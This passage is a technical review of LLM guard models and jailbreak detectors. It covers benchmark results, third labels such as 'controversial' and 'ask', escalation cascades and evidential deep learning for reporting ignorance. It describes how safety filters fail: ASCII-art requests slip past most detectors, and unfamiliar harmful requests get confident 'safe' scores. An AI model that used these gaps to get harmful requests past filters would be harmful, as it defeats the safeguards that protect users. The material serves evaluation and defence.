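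A jailbreak detector isn't meant to judge undisguised requests, but a deployed filter has to handle whatever arrives, as the researchers point out. Finding no jailbreak gives almost no evidence about whether an undisguised request is harmful. In Dempster-Shafer terms, the detector should leave its mass uncommitted and put none on "safe". Instead, its single score comes out low and the request goes through. Mariaccia and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025, and the products may have changed since.

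Guards built to judge content have improved. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) evaluated 33 systems on a new set of requests that excluded borderline material. Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, matching the best general-purpose models. A guard that gives one score can therefore catch most undisguised harmful requests.

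Dedicated jailbreak detectors still had trouble distinguishing a jailbreak format from harmful content. When the researchers put harmless requests into jailbreak formats, the dedicated detectors had a median false alarm rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests in these formats but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

The clearest case of ignorance in the benchmark is requests written in ASCII art, where words are drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters. The median system caught 11.6% of the harmful requests, and 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half. The other two also flagged most of the harmless ones. A system that can't read the picture has no evidence about the request, so it can only pass or block nearly all of them. Waibl and colleagues excluded responses without a verdict, so a system that reported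 it couldn't read the picture would have received no credit for doing so.

Familiarity with the style of the test requests can also inflate a model's score. In the first run of the benchmark, a small Mistral model led by a wide margin with 97%. The researchers had generated some of the test requests with another Mistral model, and suspected that the small one scored higher because their style was familiar. After they paraphrased those requests, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

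### Borderline requests and confident mistakes

Low confidence can come from ignorance or from conflicting evidence. The benchmarks that measure confidence don't label which cause applies to each item, so when reviewing the least confident half of the items reduces errors, nobody knows how much of the reduction comes from each cause.

Some of the recorded errors are probably disagreements over policy. Hu had two advanced language models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the Aegis benchmark, the two models agreed at 0.91, but their agreement with the official labels was only 0.68 and 0.61. On the other five benchmarks, their agreement with the labels was at least 0.84. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a guard could be marked wrong on a familiar Aegis request because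 it applies a different standard.

BELLS-O avoids this problem by excluding borderline requests, but it records only verdicts, not confidence. *CorrectGuard* tests its predictors on datasets that were not used to train them, but the guards themselves may have been trained on similar material. None of these studies runs a direct test, which would remove a whole kind of request from a guard's training data and then compare the guard's confidence on that kind with its confidence on borderline requests of kinds it was trained on.

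The more serious limitation is that reviewing the least confident verdicts misses mistakes made with high confidence. Suppose that, of 1,000 requests, 900 are familiar and clear, 60 are borderline, and 40 are of unfamiliar kinds. The guard gives middling scores to the borderline requests and to 10 of the unfamiliar ones. It gives the other 30 a harm score of 0.01, the same as most of the familiar harmless requests. An operator who reviews the 70 least confident verdicts will see all the borderline requests but only a quarter of the unfamiliar ones. To be sure of reaching the other 30, the operator would have to review every request with a score of 0.01, which is most of the traffic.

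## Guard models with a third answer

An operator would find unfamiliar requests more easily if the guard model marked them itself. Some guards have a third label between safe and unsafe, but it doesn't always indicate ignorance. Developers add such a label for at least three reasons. The guard may lack information it needs, in which case more information helps. The request may be clear but people disagree about whether to allow it, which requires a policy decision. Or an agent's action may be harmless if the user wants it and damaging otherwise, so it needs the user's consent.

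Information can also be missing from either the request or the guard's training data. Nobody could judge "Can you get me some by Friday?" without more context, and more training data would not help. Request B may be completely explicit, but the guard has nothing to compare it with. A guard learns a third label from labelled examples, as it does the other two. It can learn what a vague request looks like, but there is no obvious reason it would give that label to a kind of request that none of the examples resemble.

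### "Needs Caution"

The chip company NVIDIA added such a label to Aegis, a dataset and the guard models trained on it. For *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), twelve people annotated exchanges with language models. Besides "safe" and categories such as violence and harassment, they could choose "Needs Caution" when there was too little context to determine safety. Of the 26,541 examples, 3,461 (13%) carry that label.

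In practice, the label covered more than the ignorance that definition describes. Annotators also had to use it whenever they were unsure if a text was toxic. Their instructions gave the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be a joke or an accusation. In the policy text used for training, the same heading also covers material that is unethical or against social norms in general. The label therefore mixes missing context with annotators' doubts and minor offences that fit no other category.

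Ghosh and colleagues then trained two versions of Llama Guard on 11,000 of the examples. The defensive version counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the permissive version counted it as safe. The table compares their F1 scores, which depend on the threshold between safe and unsafe, with their AUPRC. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard's scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds.

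| Test set | F1, defensive | F1, permissive | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |

The two versions rank texts almost equally well, so they seem to differ mainly in their threshold for calling a text unsafe. The defensive version suits the strict standard of Aegis, and the permissive one suits the other two test sets. An operator could probably have got much the same effect with one model and an adjustable threshold, as Wang and Li recommend for borderline material. Nothing in these figures suggests that either version learned to recognise ignorance, although equal areas under the curve don't prove that both versions put the texts in the same order.

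The choice did affect what the guards do when they have no evidence. On Liu and colleagues' blank prompt, the permissive version gave "safe" a much higher probability than the defensive version. Both were trained on the same texts, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers counted the doubtful ones.

A year later, in *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) kept the label in a new dataset of 34,248 samples but counted it as safe in every experiment. They give two reasons for having the label. One is a matter of policy, since people who use a chatbot for gaming will tolerate more dark humour than business users, and the other is a matter of ignorance, since annotators can choose the label when they are unsure. Counting both as safe treats an annotator's uncertainty as evidence of safety, which in Dempster-Shafer terms moves the uncommitted mass to S.

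### "Controversial"

Qwen (2025), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Qwen assigned this label using disagreement between models rather than annotators' decisions. It split its training data into halves and trained two models on each half, varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model was strict and the other loose. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and any text on which the two models disagreed was labelled "controversial". Qwen trained the final guard model, Qwen3Guard, on the resulting data with all three labels.

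With ideal classifiers, this procedure would only pick out requests with middling scores. Suppose one model trains on two harmful examples for every harmless one, and the other trains on the reverse. Compared with a model trained on an even mix, the first gives twice the odds of harm and the second gives half. They disagree only if the even-mix model's probability of harm is between one third and two thirds. Both would classify a request like B that scores 0.01 as "safe".

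Real models may also disagree because they guess differently about unfamiliar text, in which case the label would partly reflect ignorance. Results on a multilingual test set may hint at this. The largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score of 92.1 on English prompts if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 74.8 if it counts as safe. Across 30 less common languages, the score falls much further, from 83.9 to 43.9, so the guard must be calling many more of the harmful prompts controversial. But the size of the drop doesn't follow the amount of training data in each language. Chinese had the largest share of the data, about 27%, and its score dropped 28 points, while Spanish had under 3% and dropped only 11.5.

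The "controversial" label captures differences in policy. The model scores 68.9 on ToxicChat in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and 82.8 in loose mode, which counts it as safe. On Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Its headline average of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks uses whichever mode scores better on each one. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival that had no choice of mode. An operator who knows which policy applies can reasonably choose a mode, but a fair comparison would also let rivals choose a threshold for each benchmark.

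Qwen also trained the 4-billion-parameter model without the extra label. The averages below come from its scores on the same seven benchmarks.

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Aegis | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Three labels, strict | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| Three labels, loose | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
| Three labels, better mode for each | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

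The whole gain comes from choosing the mode for each benchmark. On this evidence, the "controversial" label works as a threshold with two settings, which is useful for customers with different standards but doesn't represent ignorance.

### Execute, ask or refuse

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating software, so its guard has to judge actions as well as text. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a guard that executes a proposed action, asks the user about it, or refuses it. They list five reasons to ask:

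- a necessary detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment
- the target is ambiguous, as when two files have the same name
- nobody has checked a fact that the action relies on
- it is unclear whether the person making the request has the authority to do so
- the action is irreversible and has a large impact, even if the user has already authorised it

The first three are forms of ignorance, though mostly about what the user wants or the state of the system, not about whether the action is a harmful type. The last is a request for consent, and the question of authority is partly ignorance and partly a request for consent.

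The guard computes a probability for each answer: $p_E$ for execute, $p_A$ for ask and $p_R$ for refuse. If refusal is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it ignores $p_R$ and calculates

$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

The guard executes the action if $q_E$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise asks. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $q_E$ is 0.625, so the guard asks when $\tau$ is 0.68 and executes when $\tau$ is 0.5. Operators can raise $\tau$ for sensitive software. The threshold that best balanced unnecessary and missing questions was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

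Dropping $p_R$ can lead the guard to execute an action that it came close to refusing. Suppose the probabilities are 0.46 for execute, 0.10 for ask and 0.44 for refuse. Refuse is slightly less probable than execute, and $q_E$ is 0.82, so the guard executes the action despite the clear conflict between the two answers. An operator could fix this by having the guard ask whenever $p_R$ exceeds some limit.

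The training and test data consist of 9,203 steps. About half come from agents working in real applications that the researchers hosted, such as code hosting and patient records, and the rest from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled every step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

Small models given only instructions rarely asked. Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters had F1 scores of 21% to 26% on "ask", and executed 56% to 80% of the actions they should have asked about. Larger models did better, but the best general-purpose model on "ask", GPT-5.5, scored only 65%. Safety Sentry, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 89%. It asked about 5% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5% of those it should have asked about. Unlike the other models, it was trained on thousands of steps labelled by the same rules as the test,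 which must explain part of its lead.

Chen and colleagues also ran something close to a test of unfamiliarity. They kept an email service out of the training data and tested the guard on 198 steps from it. Accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of unnecessary questions rose from 5% to 16.5%. A guard that can detect unfamiliar input should ask more questions, but it should also execute fewer of the actions it ought to ask about, and this guard executed more of them (7.7% instead of 5%). Perhaps the boundary it had learned fitted the new service less well.

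Another experiment shows that "ask" often has nothing to do with evidence of harm. The researchers made pairs of records that were identical except for a note about the user's preferences, which changed the correct answer. For example, the guard should normally execute a routine edit, but it should ask first if the note says the user wants to confirm every such edit. Safety Sentry was right on 88% of the records without a note and 87% of those with one, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%.

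Asking for consent also assumes that the user is the person the guard should protect. That is usually true when an agent might delete the wrong file, but not when a chatbot user asks for help with a weapon. Asking doesn't prevent harm in the second case, because a user who wants the weapon will confirm the request.

### Warnings and reviews

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating ignorance from risk. It describes a guard for requests that include images, with four possible actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. Suppose someone asks for directions to the elevator and the picture shows flames. The hazard is established, so the assistant should warn them and help them leave safely. But if the picture shows a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the request calls for review, because the assistant should check the extinguisher's type before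 recommending it.

For each aspect of a request, such as the image or the user's intent, annotators marked whether the evidence needed to judge it was present, absent or uncertain, and then separately marked whether there was a risk. Two people labelled each example independently. They agreed on the availability of evidence 91% of the time and on risk 85% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, the figures are 0.82 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. People can apparently label missing evidence at least as consistently as they label risk, which is encouraging for training classifiers on both.

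The two annotators agreed less on when missing evidence should lead to a review. At least one chose "review" as the action in 3,752 cases, and both did in 60% of those. The category also includes cases where a rule requires verification, so it isn't purely about ignorance.

He and colleagues offered all four actions to existing guards that had been trained to answer yes or no. These guards did badly, with F1 scores between 0% and 23% on "review". The new guard, JudiAct, reached 61% on requests and 46% on proposed answers, but "review" was still its weakest category.

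Most of the improvement came from training on examples of all four actions, and apparently little came from the separate records of evidence and risk. A version trained only on the correct actions had an average F1 score of 73.8% on requests and 69.9% on answers. Adding the separate records, short written reviews and comparisons between related cases raised these to 75.2% and 70.7%. On nine public benchmarks that score the safety and usefulness of what the user finally receives, JudiAct averaged 78.9%, compared with 77.5% for the best two-label guard. In these tests, a "review" decision produced a fixed request for clarification that nobody answered, so the benchmarks could not measure how much a reply would have helped.

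### Arguing both sides

A guard can also collect evidence of safety and evidence of harm separately and still give one label. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, July 2026) introduced ARBITER, a guard that writes out a safe and an unsafe interpretation of each prompt, then decides which one the prompt supports better.

Writing all this takes time, so *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) replaces the text with 32 learned tokens: 8 for the safe interpretation, 8 for the unsafe one and 16 for the comparison. Its guard, LR-Guard, learns to make its internal states at those tokens resemble ARBITER's when ARBITER writes the corresponding text. When processing one request at a time, LR-Guard is about 19 times as fast as ARBITER, and it can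 still reconstruct the written arguments when asked.

The method makes little difference on test data from the same source as the training data. Among guards trained on WildGuard's data, ARBITER has an F1 score of 89.1, while LR-Guard and WildGuard itself both score 88.9. The gain can be larger on data from other sources. When trained on ToxicChat and tested on WildGuard's data, ARBITER scores 73.4, while a guard without this kind of reasoning scores 67.5. Considering both interpretations may help with less familiar material, though an ordinary reasoning guard did better than ARBITER in at least one such test.

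Neither guard reports how strong the two arguments were. Two strong arguments would suggest conflict and two weak ones would suggest ignorance, but the guard chooses one side in either case. Scoring each argument would be an obvious next step, but it may be hard because each argument is meant to be the strongest plausible one for its side. A fluent language model can nearly always generate a harmless reason for a strange request, so a good argument for safety isn't the same as evidence of safety.

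### Passing doubtful verdicts on

A classifier can have another system decide which of its verdicts to trust, instead of giving a third answer itself. Bachar, Levi and colleagues built such a system for moderating texts and short videos (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026). A language model judges whether an item breaks a rule and answers "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". "Inconclusive evidence" means that something about the item, such as a transcript, is unclear or missing, and these items should go to senior reviewers. "Inconclusive definition" means that the policy doesn't settle the case, which should lead to a policy change or further training. This design separates ignorance from policy disagreement more clearly than any other discussed here.

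The model chose an inconclusive code for fewer than 5% of items, so the system doesn't rely on these codes alone. A second, much simpler model combines them with the first model's token probabilities and stated confidence to estimate whether the verdict is correct. If the estimate is too low, a human reviews the item. Removing the inconclusive codes made the system more expensive, most noticeably with two small Gemini models, but the token probabilities usually mattered more.

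With GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's moderation data, Bachar and colleagues report that the system reduced the total cost from $127 to $38, with 148 items sent to reviewers. The $38 total is too low, because the reviews alone cost $80. The test set contained 150 wrong verdicts, so each costs about $0.85, and a review costs 64% of that, or $0.54. The published formula counts the saving from each caught mistake twice, by leaving the mistake out of the total and then subtracting its cost. The reported scores imply that the system caught about 100 of the 150 mistakes. Counting each saving once gives a total of roughly $120, barely less than the $127 cost of never using a reviewer. The system still does much better than escalating on the best single measure of confidence, which sent 331 items to reviewers and would cost over $200.

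The saving is small because the cost of a review is high relative to that of a mistake in this study, so a review is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. On the video data, the system sent 80 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to reviewers, but only 45 verdicts in the whole test were wrong, so escalation must have cost more than it saved. More serious harms can reverse this conclusion. At the earlier costs of 20 for a miss and 1 for a review, a 5% chance of error is enough to justify reviewing a "safe" verdict.

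In a cascade, a small model handles most cases and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model, which costs less than passing them to a person. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) cite FrugalGPT and RouteLLM, which divide ordinary questions between cheaper and more capable models. They argue that the decision to pass on a request should depend on how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. The closest test of this approach for guard models is by Faulkner and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 identified many of Granite Guardian's mistakes.

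A cascade can save a lot of compute. If the small classifier uses 1 unit per request and the large one uses 50, passing on 5% of the traffic brings the average to 3.5 units. But the cascade misses any harmful request that the small classifier doesn't pass on. If the small classifier passes on 80% of harmful requests and the large one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 76%. With a single score, request B scores 0.01 and never reaches the large classifier.

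A separate measure of ignorance would work well at the first stage, because a false alarm there uses only 50 units of computing and the user never sees it. The small classifier could therefore send the large one any request that it has no good evidence to allow. This helps only if the large classifier can correctly classify requests that the small one can't, so training both on the same examples would remove much of the benefit.

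### The cost of asking

People who get too many questions stop reading them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Chen and colleagues mention it and cite automation research going back to 1997, but they don't measure how people respond to their guard's questions. Their error rates can be used to estimate how many questions would be unnecessary. About a third of the steps in their test set called for a question, but the share is probably much lower in ordinary use. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps a day and 4 of them call for a question. If the guard asks about those 4 and 5% of the other 196, the user gets about 14 questions, 10 of them unnecessary. At the 16.5% rate from the unfamiliar email service, the user gets about 36, 32 of them unnecessary.

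Asking more questions can make the user less safe if the user then reads them less carefully. Suppose a guard asks about 85% of the actions that need a question, and the user reads 90% of the questions carefully. The user then carefully considers about 77% of those actions. If a stricter threshold makes the guard ask about 95% of them, but the extra questions reduce careful reading to 60%, the figure falls to 57%. These reading rates are invented. An operator would have to measure the real ones, perhaps by occasionally inserting a question that the user should clearly answer with no.

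Professional review requires money as well as attention. The moderation system sent 16% of the text items to people. At that rate, a service with a million items a day would need 160,000 daily reviews, which would fill more than 330 eight-hour shifts at one minute each. Abbas and colleagues recommend that developers report this load alongside accuracy. Reporting both matters especially for guards with a third label, because a guard can always make fewer mistakes by passing more items to someone else.

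Questions are also wasted when they go to the wrong person. A user can say which of two files to delete, but may not know whether an unfamiliar command is dangerous. A security specialist could find out, but can't consent for the user, and neither can set the company's policy on dark humour. A guard that uses one label for all three cases will keep sending people questions they can't answer.

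## Experiments with networks trained to report ignorance

Evidential deep learning trains a network to report ignorance without giving it a third label. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each label instead of a probability, and the less evidence it finds for all the labels combined, the more ignorance it reports. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers have argued ever since over whether the reported value measures ignorance.

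### From evidence to a score

An ordinary classifier ends by rescaling its raw scores into probabilities. Sensoy and colleagues replace that step with a function that never gives a negative number, such as one that turns every negative raw score into zero. The result is the evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ labels. The formulas of subjective logic, with a prior weight of $K$, then give

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

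where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ and $u$ is the vacuity, or ignorance. Suppose a guard with two labels outputs 1 unit of evidence for "harmful" and 17 for "safe". The alphas are 2 and 18 and add up to 20, so the harm score is 0.10 and the vacuity is also 0.10. With no evidence at all, both alphas are 1, the harm score is 0.5 and the vacuity is 1.

The "evidence" here is a number that the network computes from the input, not a count of precedents. Whether it behaves like a count depends on the training.

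The formulas also limit the vacuity to at most twice the harm score, because there are two labels and every alpha is at least 1. A score of 0.01 requires at least 98 units of evidence, so the vacuity can be at most 0.02. The network therefore can't give request B a score of 0.01 while reporting no evidence. If it works as intended, it gives B a score of 0.5, and the vacuity distinguishes B from a request with conflicting evidence. An operator who wants a base rate of 1% can apply it afterwards. But if the network wrongly gives B a lot of evidence of safety, the vacuity will also be low and won't reveal the mistake.

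### The loss

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output fits the correct label badly. For one example, with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - p_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right] + \lambda\,\text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha})\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

The squared term measures the error in the probabilities. The fraction is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as total evidence grows. The last term penalizes misleading evidence. It sets the correct label's alpha to 1, which gives $\tilde{\alpha}$, and measures how far the resulting distribution is from one with no evidence, so evidence for the correct label is not penalized. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a full penalty from the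 start could make the network settle on reporting no evidence for examples it might later learn to classify.

At full weight, the two outputs from the example have these losses:

| Evidence for harm and for safety | Harm score | Vacuity | Loss if safe | Loss if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 17 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 3.57 |

If the request is harmful, 1.62 of the 3.57 loss comes from the wrong probabilities and 1.95 from the penalty on the 17 units of misleading evidence. Reporting the evidence has a lower average loss than reporting nothing only when fewer than about 13% of such requests are harmful.

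However, the penalty applies only to training examples, so any low evidence the network reports on inputs unlike them is a side effect of training. Some related methods, called prior networks, also train on a collection of unfamiliar inputs, for which the correct output is no evidence. How well these methods work depends on how well that collection represents the inputs they receive in use.

### The original tests

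Sensoy and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. They also trained networks on five of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested them on the other five. On the unfamiliar images in both tests, the evidential network spread its probabilities more evenly over the labels than an ordinary network, an ensemble and several Bayesian methods did. On familiar images, it was about as accurate as the ordinary network for digits (99.3% against 99.4%) and more accurate for photographs (83% against 76%).

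As the researchers rotated an image of the digit 1, the ordinary network classified it as a 2 and then as a 5, with high probability each time. The evidential network's uncertainty rose once the digit had turned about 50 degrees.

They also tested the networks on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, a standard attack on image classifiers. On the digits, a network using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, kept the highest accuracy but was overconfident when wrong. The evidential network was highly uncertain about its wrong answers. The attack aimed only to cause errors, though, whereas someone attacking a guard would also want it to report plenty of evidence.

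These tests removed whole kinds of input from the training data, which guard model benchmarks don't do. But they were easier than a guard model's task in one respect. A network whose only labels are dog, frog, horse, ship and truck has no correct label for a picture of a cat, so reporting uncertainty is always right. An unfamiliar request is still either harmful or safe, and evidence from familiar requests may well apply to it.

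To compare the methods fairly, Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. Entropy can be calculated from the probabilities alone, without a second channel. The comparison is therefore evidence that the new training gave better probabilities on unfamiliar images, an improvement that a single score would also have captured.

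### What the loss rewards

The main theoretical objection, from Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), is that losses of this type give a network no incentive to represent its ignorance faithfully. In the loss above, with the harm score held at 0.10, the variance term falls from 0.009 to 0.0009 as the sum of the alphas rises from 20 to 200. Without the penalty, the network can therefore always lower its loss by reporting more evidence, however few examples it has seen. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarises later proofs that the distribution minimising an evidential loss puts all its probability on a single point, which leaves no ignorance.

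The penalty doesn't fix this. If every training example of some kind is harmless, evidence of safety is never misleading, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as that evidence grows, whether there are three examples or three thousand. If a tenth of the examples are harmful, the penalty does limit the evidence, but the average loss for any output depends only on that proportion. The best output is therefore the same for ten examples with one harmful as for a thousand with a hundred harmful. A sufficiently flexible network, trained to the minimum loss, would report the same ignorance for both, although the second set provides a hundred times as much evidence.

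Sensoy and colleagues also considered another loss, the logarithm of $S$ minus the logarithm of the correct label's alpha. It depends only on the probability of the correct label, so alphas of 2 and 18 have the same loss as alphas of 20 and 180, and the data can't determine which is right. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, examine such problems across many versions of the method and conclude that its measures of ignorance are relative rather than absolute. At best, a vacuity of 0.4 means more ignorance than 0.2, but neither value corresponds to a fixed amount.

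For ordinary probabilities, there are losses that a forecaster minimises only by reporting the true probability. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) argues that there seems to be no equivalent for distributions over probabilities. This is probably because the training data contain only labels, which can show that a probability was poor but not that the network should have been less certain about it. The paper concludes that learning about ignorance requires a prior, which then influences how much ignorance the network reports. Counting methods require the same choice of prior weight, but with a count the choice is visible.

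Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out what a broad family of evidential losses teaches a network that fits them perfectly. In the versions with a logarithmic loss, if $\eta_k$ is the true share of label $k$ among similar inputs, the target is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\,\eta_k$$

where $\nu$ is a constant that the designer sets through the weight of the penalty. The number of examples doesn't appear. The shares add up to 1, so the alphas add up to $K + \nu$ and the vacuity is $K/(K+\nu)$ everywhere in the training data. With two labels and $\nu = 100$, the target for request A is alphas of 2 and 100, with a vacuity of 0.02. A kind of request with ten precedents would have the same vacuity, and so would one with a billion. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) checked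 this on an artificial two-label task. As the network approached zero training error, its vacuity matched the formula with almost no variation between examples, for every value of $\nu$ tested.

Examples with no evidence are also hard to train on. Suppose a new kind of harmful request appears in training and both of the guard's raw scores for it are negative. The evidence is zero for both labels and stays at zero when the network's weights change slightly, so the example provides no gradient to learn from. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies this as a fundamental limitation, since the network fails to learn from the examples it most needs. The guard could then remain "ignorant" about a kind of request despite having plenty of labelled examples of it.

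### Why it sometimes works anyway

Evidential networks still get good results on unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues think this is because the networks are better understood as energy-based detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which succeed despite measuring uncertainty badly.

Some evidential networks calculate the evidence for each label as the exponential of its raw score. Raw scores of 2 and 2 give about 7.4 units of evidence for each label and a vacuity of 0.12, while raw scores of 12 and 12 give more than 160,000 units each and a vacuity of almost zero. An ordinary guard gives each label a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Unlike that probability, vacuity reflects the overall size of the raw scores, which is often smaller for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary network's energy score, the negative logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated raw scores, measures the same quantity without retraining.

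*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) provides a rough comparison on CIFAR-10. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over three types of unfamiliar image, the AUROC was 0.858 for an evidential network, 0.867 for an ordinary network's highest probability and 0.880 for the same network's energy score. The evidential network was also the least accurate classifier, at 82%, while others reached 95%, so poor training may explain part of its result.

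### Repairs

Researchers have proposed several fixes to make the evidence behave more like a count. A posterior network, proposed in 2020, condenses each input into a short list of numbers and estimates how densely the training examples of each label cluster around that point. The evidence for a label is this density multiplied by the number of training examples with that label, so an input far from all the training examples should get almost no evidence for any label. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* also builds density into the evidence. Shen and colleagues instead retrain on random resamples of the data, measure how much the results vary, and train one evidential network to imitate that variation. They report better results than existing evidential methods, but their method requires more computation.

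*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* modifies training so that the network can still learn from examples with no evidence. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, which concerns search results, accepts the theoretical criticism and treats the method as a heuristic. Its training procedure rewards the network for spreading its probability and stops early, before the distribution can collapse to a point.

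Another repair, the information bottleneck, limits how much evidence a network can produce. It appeared to work very well when researchers fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3-8B, on multiple-choice science questions and tested whether vacuity rose on questions from other collections. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that much of the apparent success came from a scoring error. The familiar questions had four options, as did 99.5% of the questions in two of the unfamiliar collections, but the released code counted five options for those two collections. Vacuity is the number of labels divided by $S$, so the extra option raised their scores. The table shows the AUROC before and after correction, using the original code.

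| Unfamiliar questions | Standard, five options | Standard, four options | Bottleneck, five options | Bottleneck, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science (ARC-E) | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| Harder science (ARC-C) | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| Mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

The original code already used four options for mathematics, and McNamara added the five-option run to show the effect. In an independent implementation, changing only the 4 in the formula to a 5 raised the standard method's AUROC on easy science from 0.494 to 0.840, which made a detector no better than chance appear good. Other projects had copied the setting, so their published figures may have the same problem, although comparisons between methods within each project are less affected.

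In the corrected results, the low AUROC on science questions from another collection is reasonable, because those questions are only slightly unfamiliar to a model trained on science questions. Vacuity did detect mathematics, but the repaired version did worse on it than the standard one. The gap was wider in the independent implementation, where the repaired version scored 0.723 and the standard one 0.898. For guard models, this is another reason not to compare vacuities between a guard with two labels and one with a dozen categories of harm.

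### Ensembles, sets and distance

A deep ensemble measures ignorance by disagreement. The developer trains several copies of a network with different random starting points and averages their probabilities. The copies tend to agree where training examples constrain them and to differ elsewhere. The entropy $H$ of the average prediction $\bar{p}$ then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

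The first part is the members' average uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. If two guards both give a harm score of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the total is again 1 bit, but 0.53 bits of it are disagreement. An ensemble can therefore distinguish ignorance from conflicting evidence when the average score is the same. It can also detect ignorance behind a low average score, as long as its members don't all make the same mistake.

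A credal classifier keeps a set of probabilities instead of their average. The set is often the range of predictions from an ensemble's members, or the combinations of those predictions. Random-set networks assign mass to groups of labels as well as to single labels, as in Dempster-Shafer theory. Distance methods measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training examples, without changing the classifier.

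*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) compared 23 methods, including most of these approaches but no random-set networks. It used image classifiers with 1,000 labels (ImageNet) and 10 labels (CIFAR-10). "Near" images resemble the familiar ones but belong to new categories, and "far" images differ more. The table gives a selection of the AUROC results.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
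|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
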